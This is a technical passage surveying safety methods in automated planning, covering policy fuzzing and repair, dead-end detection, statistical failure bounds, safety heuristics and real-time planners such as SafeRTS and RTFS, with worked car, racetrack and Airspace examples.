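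The team ran each version of the fuzzer 1,000 times on every test problem. Where outcomes were uncertain, fuzzers that used the distance found many more unsafe runs than one that picked outcomes at random, except in the block-stacking problems, where no version found any. Fuzzers that looked further ahead before choosing an outcome found the most unsafe runs but took by far the longest. Where each action had only one possible outcome, the fuzzer had nothing to choose, so all versions behaved identically.

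*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) gives some independent support for fuzzing. Its fuzzers found more faults than random testing in every case except a simulated lunar lander, where all the methods did equally well. On an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one of its two fuzzers found on average 175% more faults than the other.

Jain and colleagues then tested the oracles on up to 1,000 states per problem, with a limit of 30 minutes and 12 GB for each. Repeatedly updating all states, as in the worked example, almost always ran out of memory. TarjanSafe was the most effective method overall and confirmed most bugs in a fraction of a second. LRTDP, an older algorithm that updates only the states it reaches in simulated runs, was slightly slower on most states but did better on the hardest proofs that a state was unsafe.

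A more restricted test checks whether the policy could have avoided failure by changing at most one decision, or at most two, on any run. A positive result would also help a designer, since a policy that needs only one change is easier to repair. Contrary to expectation, the restriction did not make bugs quicker to confirm, and it missed many of them. Often the easiest way to stay safe is to repeat a loop forever. If the loop includes even one changed decision, the policy makes that change infinitely often, which exceeds the limit. The restricted search then has to find another way to stay safe, which may not exist.

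When TarjanSafe analysed whole unsafe runs, it found at least one fault in 86% of them, and nearly always exactly one. It may have found none in the others because the run started in an unsafe state and contained no fault, or because the search exceeded its limits before reaching an answer.

Cascioli and colleagues then repaired the faults. Their policies were sets of decision trees whose outputs are summed to score each action. For each fault, their method changes the numbers at the ends of the branches as little as possible while forcing a different decision in that state. It then fuzzes the new policy to find more faults and repeats. Over 13 kinds of problem, with very few exceptions, this substantially reduced the share of starting states from which the policy could fail, and the policy reached its goals at least as often as before. The repairs also carried over to similar states, because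 many states share the same branches.

A policy that never makes a faulty decision can still fail if it starts in an unsafe state. Cascioli and colleagues prove that a policy without faults is safe when every starting state is safe, which was true of 12 of their 13 kinds of problem. Even then, showing that no faults remain requires a verification program, because fuzzing cannot do it. These programs proved some of the repaired policies safe but often ran out of time.

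### Quick tests for dead ends

A planner that generates many thousands of states cannot run a separate search from each one, so planning researchers have developed dead-end detectors. These are fast tests that report a dead end only when no goal is reachable. A designer can run one on the states that a safety predicate marks safe. If it reports a dead end, the predicate is not strong. The predicate may still not be strong when the detector reports nothing, because every practical detector misses some dead ends.

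One kind of detector looks for traps, which Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner (2016) define in *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends* as conditions that stay true once they become true, whatever the agent does. If a trap also rules out the goal, every state that meets its condition is a dead end. No action takes the agent out of a trap, whereas an invariant set used for safety only requires that, in each state, some action keeps the agent inside.

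The algorithm for finding traps first lists every combination of up to k facts that cannot be true together with the goal. It then removes each combination from which some action can lead to a state that no remaining combination describes, and the combinations left at the end form a trap.

They illustrate this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player can push blocks but not pull them. A block stands in the centre of a three-by-three grid, and the goal is to get it to the middle of the top row. With k = 1, the list starts with the block's eight possible positions away from the goal. The algorithm removes the centre, because one push from there reaches the goal, and keeps the other seven. A block on the left-hand edge, for instance, can only move up or down, because the player would have to stand outside the grid to push it towards the middle. The planner can then recognise every dead end in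 this puzzle by looking up the block's position in the list.

With a small k, the algorithm misses dead ends that depend on several facts at once. In a second puzzle, two blocks obstruct the player in a narrow passage, and the algorithm needs three facts to recognise all the dead ends (the positions of both blocks and of the player). With k = 2, it finds only those where the blocks are next to each other. The running time grows exponentially with k, so choosing a large value is impractical. In tests on eight kinds of problem, the algorithm took an average of 0.1 seconds to compute the traps for k = 1 and 287 seconds for k = 2.

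Lipovetzky and colleagues compared traps with two standard heuristics, h¹ and h², which are based on one or two facts at a time and must be recomputed for every state. Neither approach was better in every domain. Over the same 10,000 expanded states in each problem, traps with k = 2 removed 9,549 dead ends in a tiling domain, while h² removed 7,777. In peg solitaire, traps removed none and h² removed 1,155.

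h¹ can fail to detect a dead end that a trap detects. In one small example, two counters start at 1 and both have to reach 3, but raising either to 3 resets the other to 1. The goal is impossible, but h¹ ignores the resets and estimates that it is two steps away. The trap for k = 1 consists of four facts, which are that the first counter is at 1, the first is at 2, the second is at 1, and the second is at 2. At least one of these is always true, because any action that makes one false makes another true, so the counters can never both be at 3.

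Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Search and Learn*, remove the need to choose k in advance. Their planner learns traps from the dead ends it meets during search, then drops details the proof does not need, so that each trap also covers states the planner has not yet visited. They also let a trap have exits, as long as every exit leads to a dead end that another detector recognises. Together, the trap and the detector can cover states that neither would catch alone.

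*SixthSense* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2010) learns short explanations of dead ends, called nogoods, for problems with uncertain outcomes. For example, a Mars rover that has flipped upside down cannot reach its goal, wherever it is and whichever way its wheels point, so the single fact "upside down" covers millions of states. The program guesses a nogood from dead ends that the planner has already found and checks that it contradicts about a hundred known conditions for success. It then tries to prove the guess with a fast approximate test of whether the goal is reachable. This test accepts only true nogoods, but it also rejects some true ones. Kolobov and colleagues prove that deciding exactly whether a guess is a nogood is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

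Nogoods cut the planner's memory use by as much as 90% on the largest problems and typically cut its running time by 30% or more. SixthSense can miss a pattern that is common overall but rare in any one form. For example, in a domain with exploding blocks, a block is stuck if there is any exploded block above it in the stack. SixthSense has to express this rule as a separate nogood for each arrangement, and each arrangement appears too rarely for the program to learn its nogood.

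In *Learning Generalized Unsolvability Heuristics for Classical Planning*, Ståhlberg, Francès and Seipp learn one formula that recognizes dead ends across a family of problems. In one family, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners that each work only once, and must tighten nuts at the far end. The agent is in a dead end exactly when there are fewer usable spanners that it carries or can still pick up than loose nuts. Their program explores small problems completely, labels each state as solvable or unsolvable, and searches for a simple formula that separates the two groups.

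In the training problems, the more cautious of the formulas learned by Ståhlberg and colleagues never labels a solvable state a dead end, but nothing guarantees this for larger problems. The lack of a guarantee is a serious weakness compared with traps and nogoods, which never make this mistake, and it is typical of safety estimates learned from data. Here, though, a person can read the formula and try to prove it correct. Ståhlberg and colleagues did so for some families of problems, showing that the learned formula identifies all the dead ends and no other states.

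When outcomes are uncertain, even a perfect detector of dead ends would miss many unsafe states, such as that of the car approaching its parking place on an icy road. Many detectors simplify the problem by treating each possible outcome as if the agent could choose it. Hofmann and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, point out that a dead end in the simplified problem is always a dead end in the original, but that the reverse does not hold. An agent that cannot reach the goal even by choosing the outcomes cannot reach it when they are left to chance. But if the agent needs favorable outcomes to reach the goal, the simplified problem does not show the danger, because it lets the agent choose them.

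### When there is no model

Without a model, the designer can only run the system and count failures. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because at any higher rate there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. With 3,000 trials, the bound is 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials. A single failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and if the designer responds by changing the policy, they have to restart the count.

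The bound limits the probability of failure in a single trial, so the expected number of failures also depends on how many trials the system runs in service. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day at a failure rate of 0.1% would have about ten failures a day. The bound also holds only for the conditions from which the designer drew the trials, so 3,000 trips in dry weather provide almost no evidence about safety on ice.

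When a fuzzer picks unlikely outcomes on purpose, the share of its runs that fail is not a valid estimate of the failure rate in service. In the block-stacking problems, only the fuzzer that picked outcomes at random can be used to bound a failure rate. Its 1,000 runs without a failure put the rate below about 0.3% on each problem, for starting states and outcomes drawn the same way.

A low failure rate is also a weaker result than a proof of safety. Suppose a policy in the worked example always chooses a1, which leads to B once in 10,000 attempts. There is about a 74% chance that 3,000 trials would pass without a failure, and the designer would probably never learn that a2 was the better choice. With a model that lists B among the outcomes of a1, the fault shows up within two rounds of the backup.

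## Estimating the distance to safety

A safety predicate cannot guide a planner's search for a safety proof. It returns "unknown" both for a state one step from safety and for a state fifty steps away, so the planner needs another function to decide which states to expand first.

For the car on the line, speed can serve as that function. On a clear road, a breadth-first search that does not check for repeated states may expand 121 nodes before it finds a way to stop from speed 5, and 29,524 from speed 10. A search that always expands the slowest state found so far needs only five expansions from speed 5 and ten from speed 10.

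### Steps to the nearest safe state

In the formal definition that Cserna and colleagues gave in 2019, a safety heuristic is a function

d_safe: N → {0, 1, 2, …}

that estimates the minimum number of transitions between a state and any safe state. The user of the planner supplies it, like the safety predicate, and the definition sets no limit on its error.

A program can compute the true distance to safety by working outwards from the states in which the system has already reached it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a series of growing sets. R₀ contains those states, and R_{n+1} adds to R_n every permitted state in which some action leads into R_n. The true distance of a state is the number of the first set that contains it, or infinity if no set does. A car at speed 5 with the wall in the 11th cell ahead first appears in R₅. If the wall is in the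 8th cell, the car never appears in any set, so its distance is infinite.

Systems that move continuously have a similar measure, the minimum time-to-reach. *Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering for Safe, Fair, and Efficient Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) defines it as the shortest time in which a vehicle can reach a target set without entering the failure region, or as infinite if the vehicle cannot do so.

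Computing the true distance for every state is too much work in a large system, for the same reason that backward propagation from failure states ran out of memory in Schmalz and Jain's tests. A planner also evaluates each state it generates, so the estimate must be quick to compute.

### Leaving out the obstacles

Planning researchers have a standard method for making quick estimates, which Helmert and Röger (2025) explain to students in *Planning and Optimization*. The designer simplifies the problem, for example by removing some of its constraints, solves the simpler version, and uses the cost of its solution as the heuristic for the real problem. In their example, a route planner drops the requirement to stay on roads. The heuristic is then the straight-line distance, which takes one formula to compute and is never longer than the route by road.

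The natural constraint to drop for a safety heuristic is obstacle avoidance. Cserna and colleagues dropped it in their test problems, and each resulting problem has a very simple solution.

On the racetrack, the car's speed has a horizontal and a vertical component, and the driver can change each by at most one per step. With no obstacles, the driver can reduce both together, so the larger one determines how long the car takes to stop:

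d_safe = max(|v_x|, |v_y|).

A car that moves four cells to the right and three cells up per step therefore needs four steps. This estimate is exact on an empty track.

In the traffic grid, the estimate is the Manhattan distance from the agent to the nearest bunker, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between them. For a bunker three cells to the right and one cell down, the estimate is four, the number of steps the agent would need without traffic. Traffic may force the agent to wait or take a detour, so the real trip can be longer than the estimate but never shorter. Because the bunkers don't move, a program can compute the distance for all 2,500 cells in advance and look it up during the search.

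In Airspace, the agent can descend one level per step and is safe at altitude 1, so the estimate is its altitude minus one. At altitude 0 the formula gives −1, which the definition does not allow, but this does no harm because the predicate already marks those states as safe.

People who understood the problems devised these formulas, but a program can do the simplifying if the designer has written the model in a planning language. Each action in such a model makes some facts true and others false. The most common simplification, delete relaxation, drops the effects that make facts false. For example, a robot that drives from the yard into the garage is then in both places at once, and can still take any action that requires it to be in the yard. A planner could use the safety predicate as the goal of this simplified problem and take the length of a solution as d_safe. Hoffmann (2011), in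 *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, notes that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, so no fast method is known, and practical planners look for a reasonably short one instead.

### Why the estimate may be too high

All three formulas give lower bounds on the true distance, which makes them admissible heuristics. A* requires admissibility to guarantee an optimal path, but a safety proof can use any path to a marked state, optimal or not, as long as the planner finds it in time.

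Cserna and colleagues therefore look for proofs with a greedy best-first search, which always expands the state with the lowest d_safe and ignores the number of steps already taken. Only the order of the estimates affects this search, so it would expand the same nodes even if every estimate were ten times too high.

A more accurate estimate can even make a greedy search slower. Wilt and Ruml (2016), in *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search*, tested two heuristics on 51 problems from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from peg to peg. One heuristic counted the moves needed for the eight largest of the twelve disks. The other added the moves needed for the four smallest, which brought it closer to the true distance. With the second heuristic, A* expanded about 2.2 million nodes on average instead of 4.6 million, but greedy search expanded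 36,023 instead of 771. The player often has to move the small disks out of place to free a large one. These moves raise the second heuristic but not the first, so greedy search puts them off when it uses the second.

Ranking states in the correct order matters more than estimating their exact distances, and Chrestien, Pevný and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, recommend training learned heuristics to rank. *Speedy Versus Greedy Search* (Wilt and Ruml, 2015) gives a reason to count steps, as d_safe does, rather than fuel or some other cost. It found that heuristics that estimated the number of remaining steps tended to have smaller local minima than those that estimated cost. A local minimum is a group of states from which the search can reach its target only by passing through a state with a higher estimate.

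Suppose an agent in the traffic grid has one bunker two cells to the east, behind a long wall, and another four cells to the west, across open ground. Its Manhattan distance to the nearest bunker is two. This estimate stays at two if the agent waits and rises to three if it steps west. Because the traffic moves, the time is part of the state, so each wait produces a new state with an estimate of two. A greedy search would keep expanding these states forever and never try stepping west. The designer can prevent this by keeping the walls in the simplified problem and dropping only the moving obstacles. The stored distance is then four, and it falls with each step west.

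A bad estimate cannot make the search accept a false proof, because a proof is an actual path to a marked state. But a bad estimate can waste time, and if the planner runs out of expansions before it finds a path, it has to treat a state that may well be safe as unproven.

*Real-Time Planning for Robots* (Cserna, 2019) gives an idea of how much time a directed search can save. A simulated car had to plan a route along 100 metres of road and be able to stop. One planner searched exhaustively for a route that ended at a standstill. The other first found a fast route, then searched from states along it for a way to stop, favouring states that were slower and closer to the end of the road. The second planner expanded about a thousandth as many nodes. This difference overstates the heuristic's effect, since dividing the search in two also helped, and only the second planner could use hard braking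 in an emergency.

### What the estimate misses in Airspace

The most detailed measurements of a safety heuristic come from Airspace, a problem that Cserna and colleagues designed so that no single decision has too much influence on the result. On a racetrack, an early choice between two routes can delay the car a great deal, even if the planner could not tell which was better. In Airspace, the agent can usually change its altitude within a small part of the journey.

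At each step, the agent climbs one level, descends one level or stays level, and the straight line to its new position must be free of obstacles. Each cell above altitude 1 contains an obstacle with probability p. An agent that flies level at altitude a passes through a cells per step, so its chance of a collision on that step is

1 − (1 − p)^a.

With p = 0.05, this is 14% at altitude 3, 40% at altitude 10 and 62% at altitude 19.

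The team then attempted safety proofs from 100,000 states at each altitude, on a map 20 levels high. These are the averages for six of the altitudes:

| Altitude | d_safe | Share of states that are safe | Length of proof | Expansions, successful proof | Expansions, failed proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.70 | 14 | 18 | 3 |
| 13 | 12 | 0.51 | 20 | 32 | 8 |
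| 16 | 15 | 0.27 | 27 | 53 | 14 |
| 19 | 18 | 0.06 | 32 | 68 | 7 |

The estimate is two steps too low at altitude 3, five at altitude 10 and 14 at altitude 19. Part of this gap probably comes from how the team counted steps. An agent at altitude 3 can usually descend to safety in two steps, so an average of four suggests that the count includes the starting state and continues down to altitude 0. But this would add two steps at every altitude, so it cannot explain why the gap grows. At higher altitudes, the agent more often has to fly level or climb to get around an obstacle before it can descend.

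Even where the estimate is far too low, it guides the search fairly well. A successful proof at altitude 19 takes 68 expansions to find a 32-step path, so roughly half of the expansions are on the path.

The estimate is much less useful for predicting whether a path to safety exists. At altitude 19, it is 18 for all 100,000 states, but about 94,000 of them have no such path. The average proof length covers only the other 6,000. A finite value of d_safe therefore approximates the number of steps the agent would need to reach safety if nothing were in the way, but it cannot be used to tell whether the path is blocked.

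A planner cannot avoid unsafe states by staying low without also slowing down, because its altitude is also its speed. At this obstacle density, a perfect planner averages a speed of 13, and about half of all states at altitude 13 are unsafe.

In Airspace, a failed attempt takes few expansions because an agent with no way down soon runs out of moves. Failures still add up where most states are unsafe. If a planner picked states at altitude 19 at random, it would fail about 16 times for each success and use about 178 expansions per state proved safe, instead of 68. In other problems, a single dead end can take far longer to search. In *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024), an ordinary best-first search for a goal ran into dead ends in 18 instances and went through 4,431 nodes as a result, an average of about 246 each.

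Some heuristics can return infinity when a problem has no solution under delete relaxation. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains that the real problem then has no solution either. The real problem may also be unsolvable when the relaxed one has a solution, but Hoffmann proved that this never happens in 24 of the 30 standard planning domains he studied, if the planner uses the length of the shortest relaxed solution. The proofs cover the usual goals in those domains, so they may not apply if a designer replaces the goal with a safety predicate.

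The word "safe" can mislead here. Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, calls a heuristic "safe" if it assigns infinity only to states from which no solution exists. The racetrack formula never assigns infinity, so it is safe in this sense, even though it assigns a finite number to a car that is certain to crash.

### Steps, margin and probability

The number of steps to safety is easy to confuse with two other quantities, the margin to the nearest failure and the probability of failure. They can rank the same states quite differently. Suppose that a walking robot is on a mountain, where failure means going over a cliff and the only refuge is a hut. It could be in one of three places:

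- on a narrow ledge two steps from the hut, with a 2% chance of slipping over the edge at each step;
- on a path with a handrail four steps from the hut, where the chance is 0.01% per step;
- on open ground five steps from the hut and well away from the cliff, but on ice that slopes towards it, where the chance of sliding over is 0.1% per step.

| Place | Steps to the hut | Distance to the edge | Chance of going over on the way |
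|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | **2** | 0.2 m | 4% |
| Path with handrail | 4 | 0.3 m | **0.04%** |
| Open ground | 5 | **10 m** | 0.5% |

The ledge is best by the number of steps, the open ground by the margin, and the path by the probability of failure.

The number of steps is the right measure for finding a safety proof because it indicates which states the search should expand next. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous a place is, and a planner that used d_safe to choose the robot's position would send the robot to the ledge.

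The margin is often the easiest to measure, since a sensor can detect the distance to an edge or a wall. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes failure with a margin function that is negative in exactly the failure states. But the current margin can be misleading. The car at speed 5 with the wall in the 8th cell has seven free cells in front of it and is certain to crash, while a car at speed 1 with the wall in the next cell has none and can still stop. A shield therefore needs a safety value function, which gives the worst margin ahead if the system acts as safely as possible. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a system as "doomed to fail" if this value is negative.

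A designer needs the probability of failure when the system has to choose between risky options, and safety critics estimate this quantity. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) contrasts the usual approach in reinforcement learning, which limits the expected cost of failures, with a requirement that the probability of failure be exactly zero. If going over the cliff has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, the robot is allowed to walk to the hut from the path or the open ground but not from the ledge. If the probability has to be zero, all three places are unacceptable, even though one is a hundred times less risky than another.

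The number of steps to safety also depends on chance, so the same policy may take two steps on one attempt and six on the next. *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems* (2024) treats a system's distance from its safe set and the time it takes to return there as separate random quantities, and derives an equation for the distribution of each.

### How the goal heuristic differs

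The heuristic that guides a planner to its goal can rank states in the opposite order to d_safe. In the earlier example, the car was at speed 4 with the wall in the 13th cell ahead. Suppose its goal is to park in the 12th cell, and the goal heuristic h divides the remaining distance by an estimated top speed of 5.

| Action | New speed | Cells to the goal | h | d_safe | True distance to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
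| speed up | 5 | 7 | **1.4** | 5 | infinite |
| hold | 4 | 8 | 1.6 | 4 | 4 |
| brake | 3 | 9 | 1.8 | **3** | 3 |

The goal heuristic favours speeding up, which makes the crash unavoidable. The error arises because the heuristic ignores braking, so it always rates the faster of two cars that started from the same place more highly. Its estimate of 1.4 is still a valid lower bound on the number of steps to the goal, even though the car can no longer reach it.

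d_safe favours braking, but it does not reveal the danger either, because it would give the same three values on an empty road.

d_safe also cannot replace the goal heuristic. It reaches its minimum of zero when the car stands still, so a planner that followed it alone would stop the car and never move it again. Cserna and colleagues' planner therefore uses the goal heuristic to pick a promising state, then uses d_safe to search from that state for a safety proof.

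## Searching for a goal while keeping a route to safety

A planner that controls a moving machine often must choose an action before it has found a complete route to the goal. In real-time heuristic search, the planner has a fixed amount of time for each decision, and the machine carries out one action while the planner works out the next. By the time the planner discovers that its route ends at a wall, the machine may be going too fast to stop. In 2018, Cserna and colleagues measured how often this happens to a standard real-time planner and proposed a new one, SafeRTS, which looks for a safety proof before it commits the machine to a path.

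### Heading for the most promising state

SafeRTS extends LSS-LRTA* (Local Search Space Learning Real-Time A*), which Koenig and Sun published in 2009. In each round, LSS-LRTA* runs A* from the agent's current state until it reaches a limit on node expansions. The states it has generated but not yet expanded form the frontier. The planner then updates its heuristic, commits the agent to the path to the frontier state with the lowest f, and starts the next round from there.

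LSS-LRTA* updates its h values to prevent endless loops. *Real-time Safe Interval Path Planning* (Thomas, Ruml and Shimony, 2024) describes how an agent could move to a neighbouring state because it looks better, find that the first state now looks better, and go back and forth forever. The update works backwards from the frontier and raises the h value of each expanded state to match what the search has found beyond it. A state that turned out worse than estimated therefore looks less attractive on the next visit. If the number of states is finite, the heuristic is well-behaved, and a goal is reachable from every state, the agent always reaches a goal.

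That last condition rules out dead ends. In the earlier example, the car is moving at speed 4, with the wall in the 13th cell ahead and its parking place in the 12th. The goal heuristic assumes a top speed of 5 and favours speeding up, so LSS-LRTA* makes a crash unavoidable if it has time for only one expansion.

More planning time reduces the problem but does not remove it. Cserna and colleagues tested LSS-LRTA* on 100 random versions of the traffic grid. Each cell had a 50% chance of starting with an obstacle. The obstacles moved along rows or columns, turned back at the edges and passed through one another. The agent could wait or move in four directions and knew in advance how every obstacle would move.

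The racetrack test used three maps, including one that the team filled with scattered obstacles. On each map, the team picked 25 starting cells at random from those at least 90% as far from the goal as the farthest cell. They measured planning time in node expansions per action so the results would not depend on the computer's speed. LSS-LRTA* crashed more often when it had fewer expansions per action, but it still crashed in both tests when it had 1,000.

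### Proving the best state safe

SafeRTS keeps the A* search and the learning step, and adds a search guided by d_safe. A round of planning goes as follows:

1. Run A* for b expansions, where b starts at 10.
2. Take the frontier state with the lowest f and search from it for a safe state, always expanding the state with the lowest d_safe. Stop after b expansions.
3. If the search succeeds, record every state on the path as safe and set b back to 10. If it fails, double b.
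4. Repeat these steps until the time for the round runs out.
5. Mark the predecessors of every safe state as safe, update the h values, choose a target and move.

The planner cannot predict whether a proof will be easy, difficult or impossible. The limit b stops it from spending the whole round on one unsafe state, and doubling b lets it attempt harder proofs later. The planner does not add states expanded during a proof to the A* tree, because the proof may have reached them by an indirect path, and their inflated path costs would distort the learning step.

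To choose a target, SafeRTS goes through the frontier states in order of f. For each one, it traces the path back toward the agent and picks the deepest state known to be safe. Cserna and colleagues call this rule "safe-toward-best". If no path contains a safe state, the agent stays where it is, if it can, and the planner continues the same search in the next round.

The table traces the steps in the car example. To keep the trace short, b starts at 1 and the planner has 13 expansions in total. An entry of "9/4" means that the car is in cell 9, counting from its starting cell, at speed 4.

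| Stage | b | States expanded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 1 | 0/4 | 5/5 has the lowest f |
| Prove 5/5 | 1 | 5/5 | no safe state found |
| Explore | 2 | 5/5, 10/5 | 10/5 has no way on; 9/4 is now best |
| Prove 9/4 | 2 | 9/4, 12/3 | every path hits the wall |
| Explore | 4 | 9/4, 4/4, 9/5, 8/4 | 3/3 is now best |
| Prove 3/3 | 4 | 3/3, 5/2, 6/1 | the car can stop in cell 6 |

The car brakes to speed 3. The planner has recorded 5/2 and 6/1 as safe, which gives the car a backup plan. In the next round, expanding 3/3 once generates 5/2 again, so the car has a safe action even if every new proof fails.

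With the same 13 expansions, LSS-LRTA* commits the car to a path that ends in cell 11 at speed 3 or 4, and the car hits the wall on its next move. SafeRTS is somewhat too cautious here, because holding speed 4 would also have been safe. The car could still have stopped in cell 10, but the planner ran out of time before proving this.

### Two simpler planners

Cserna and colleagues also tried two planners that use the safety predicate without a safety heuristic. One of them, S0, modifies LSS-LRTA* to apply the predicate to every state that A* generates and to prefer paths that contain a safe state. In the car example, A* generates no state slower than speed 2 in 13 expansions, so S0 finds no safe state and makes the same fatal choice as LSS-LRTA*.

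The other planner, simple safe search, begins each round by searching breadth-first through the states within k steps until it finds a safe one. It then spends the remaining expansions searching for the goal. From the car's starting state, it needs between 13 and 25 expansions to find that the car can stop, depending on the order in which it tries the actions, while the d_safe search would need four.

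Simple safe search guarantees that the agent stays safe if it starts in a safe state, a safe state always lies within k steps, and the planner has time to search all k levels. The drawback on the racetrack is the speed limit of k − 1 mentioned earlier. With k set to 10, simple safe search kept the agent much safer than LSS-LRTA* did in both tests, but it failed to reach the goal in some runs when planning time was short.

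S0 did better than LSS-LRTA* in both tests and better than simple safe search on the racetrack. In traffic, S0 sometimes failed to reach the goal within the time limit. SafeRTS never failed in either test. Its cars were also faster on average than those of the two simpler planners, and it reached the goal sooner than the other real-time methods.

In traffic, SafeRTS took almost as little time as A*, although A* had an unfair advantage. A* plans the whole route before the agent moves, and on a real street the obstacles would have moved by the time it finished planning.

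### What the guarantees require

Cserna and colleagues prove that SafeRTS keeps the agent safe and eventually brings it to a goal, under these assumptions:

- the number of states is finite;
- h never overestimates the remaining cost, and never falls by more than the cost of a step;
- every action costs at least some fixed positive amount;
- the starting state and the goals are safe;
- a goal is reachable from every safe state;
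- the agent can stay where it is in every safe state.

The agent stays safe because it begins in a safe state and moves only to other safe states. If the search has not yet found another safe state, the agent waits while the search tree grows. The search must eventually find one because the number of states is finite and a goal is safe and reachable.

An agent could still stay safe and wander in circles for ever, so the team also has to show that it makes progress. Suppose the agent goes round a loop without the planner raising any h value. Then the h value of each state must be at least the cost of the next move plus the h value of the state it leads to. Adding these up around the loop gives

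h(s) ≥ (total cost of the loop) + h(s),

which is impossible when costs are positive. Every loop therefore raises at least one h value, and by at least some minimum amount. Since h never exceeds the true remaining cost, this can happen only a finite number of times, and the agent must eventually leave any loop.

These proofs do not cover the tested version of SafeRTS. They assume a different rule for choosing targets, "best-safe", under which the agent goes to the marked state that A* expanded most recently. On the racetrack, every marked state is a standstill, so the car would plan from one stop to the next. The argument for progress requires the target to be a state that A* has expanded, but safe-toward-best can choose a state on the frontier, as it did in the car example.

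Cserna and colleagues plotted safe-toward-best because it seemed to perform slightly better, and they describe its perfect record on the racetrack as what the theorem predicts. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not guarantee that safe-toward-best reaches the goal. The agent is probably still safe, since it moves only to states from which the planner has recorded a path to a marked state. The safety heuristic, d_safe, makes the planner faster and less conservative, but the safety proof for best-safe never mentions it, so the theorem would hold without it.

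Two of the assumptions do not hold in Traffic, because the agent does not always start in a bunker and the obstacles may cut it off from the goal. SafeRTS still succeeded in every run, which is good evidence that it works on grids of this kind but does not guarantee it.

Some assumptions of this sort are unavoidable. Cserna and colleagues show this with a forked path, where one branch leads to the only goal and the other to a dead end. Suppose the planner can expand k states before it must choose, and each branch starts with k + 1 states that have identical h and d_safe values. The planner cannot tell the branches apart, so it must choose arbitrarily. Whichever branch it picks, there is a version of the problem with the goal on the other one. So no planner with a limited lookahead can keep the agent safe, or reach the goal, in every problem.

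The argument works only if the agent has to move on at the fork. If it could wait there, it could search for as long as necessary, which is why the ability to stay in a safe state matters so much in the theorems. A better safety heuristic helps if it can distinguish the two branches, but a faster computer does not help in general, because the identical stretches could always be longer.

### Leaving the proofs until last

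In the car example, SafeRTS tried and failed to prove 5/5 and 9/4 safe, then expanded both states again when it returned to exploring. In 2019, Cserna and colleagues argued that alternating between the two searches causes this wasted effort, and that a planner should finish exploring before it attempts any proofs.

They compare a state inside the search tree with a state on the frontier. If every route from the inner state to safety crosses the frontier, the shortest proof for the inner state contains a shorter proof for some frontier state. That shorter proof takes less work and also establishes that the inner state is safe, because the planner passes safety back to all predecessors. If a route to safety lies entirely inside the tree, the planner has already found it and needs no further search. Exploring further before attempting the proofs therefore never increases the remaining work and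 often reduces it.

The theorem counts the steps needed for the shortest possible proofs, which a greedy search on d_safe does not always find. It also compares only the effort of proving states safe, so it does not imply that the agent reaches the goal sooner. A planner that leaves its proofs until last needs an exact time limit in advance, whereas SafeRTS may already have a proof to use if it is interrupted halfway through a round.

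The new framework, RTFS (Real-time Framework for Safety), divides the time in each round in advance. The designer chooses what share goes to exploration, which search to explore with, how to divide the rest among the proofs, and how to pick the target. When a proof attempt exhausts every path without finding safety, the planner also removes those dead-end states so that no later search expands them. For SafeRTS on Airspace, this would have avoided only 0.5% to 2.5% of expansions, and the effect on performance was not statistically significant.

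To isolate the effect of the order, the team built RTFS-0, which resembles SafeRTS as closely as possible but attempts its proofs after exploring. They compared both planners with an oracle, a version of LSS-LRTA* that is given every dead end in advance. All the planners avoided every dead end in these tests, so the results compare only their speed.

On Airspace, RTFS-0 flew faster than SafeRTS and came closer to the oracle as planning time increased. On a version with fewer obstacles, weighting h by 1.1 in the A* search, which makes the tree deeper and narrower, raised the average speed by up to 20%. Combining this weight with spending only 10% of the time on exploration doubled the speed. Cserna and colleagues do not recommend these settings for other problems.

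The result was the opposite on the racetrack, where SafeRTS reached the goal sooner than RTFS-0 with short and medium planning times, although RTFS-0's car drove faster. SafeRTS also beat the oracle. RTFS-0 worked as intended and proved the most promising frontier state safe in every round, while SafeRTS, with 20 expansions per action, chose on average the seventh most promising.

Cserna and colleagues conclude that the racetrack is a poor test of safe planners. A shorter version of their paper leaves out the racetrack and traffic results because of "multiple undesirable phenomena". There is a good argument for dropping the racetrack, although dropping a test after an unwelcome result always invites suspicion. The oracle, for which safety is never a concern, became 50 times slower when it had more time to plan. The team suspects that the car kept returning to the same places while the planner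 corrected its h values, which has little to do with safety proofs.

Airspace avoids the problem because the agent always moves forward and never visits a state twice. But the team designed Airspace themselves, and the traffic results were too erratic to favour either planner. The case for proving safety last therefore rests on a sound argument about effort and one favourable test problem. On a map with many detours, a designer would be wise to try both orders.

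### A stopping plan for city streets

A self-driving car also has to replan about ten times per second. A common method, which Cserna and colleagues call plan-to-stop, is the exhaustive search from the driving test described earlier. Every plan has to leave room for the car to stop at its end, but the car rarely stops because a new plan replaces the old one first.

Their own planner, SafeTLP (Safe Temporal Lattice Planning), needed about a thousandth as many expansions. Once it has a fast route, it looks for a way to stop from the route's last state. If there is none, it steps back to the previous state and tries again. Suppose the fast route has three segments, a, b and c. If the car can stop after a but not after b or c, the final plan is a followed by the stopping route. If no state on the fast route works, SafeTLP searches exhaustively from the car's current state, so it always finds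 a safe plan if one exists.

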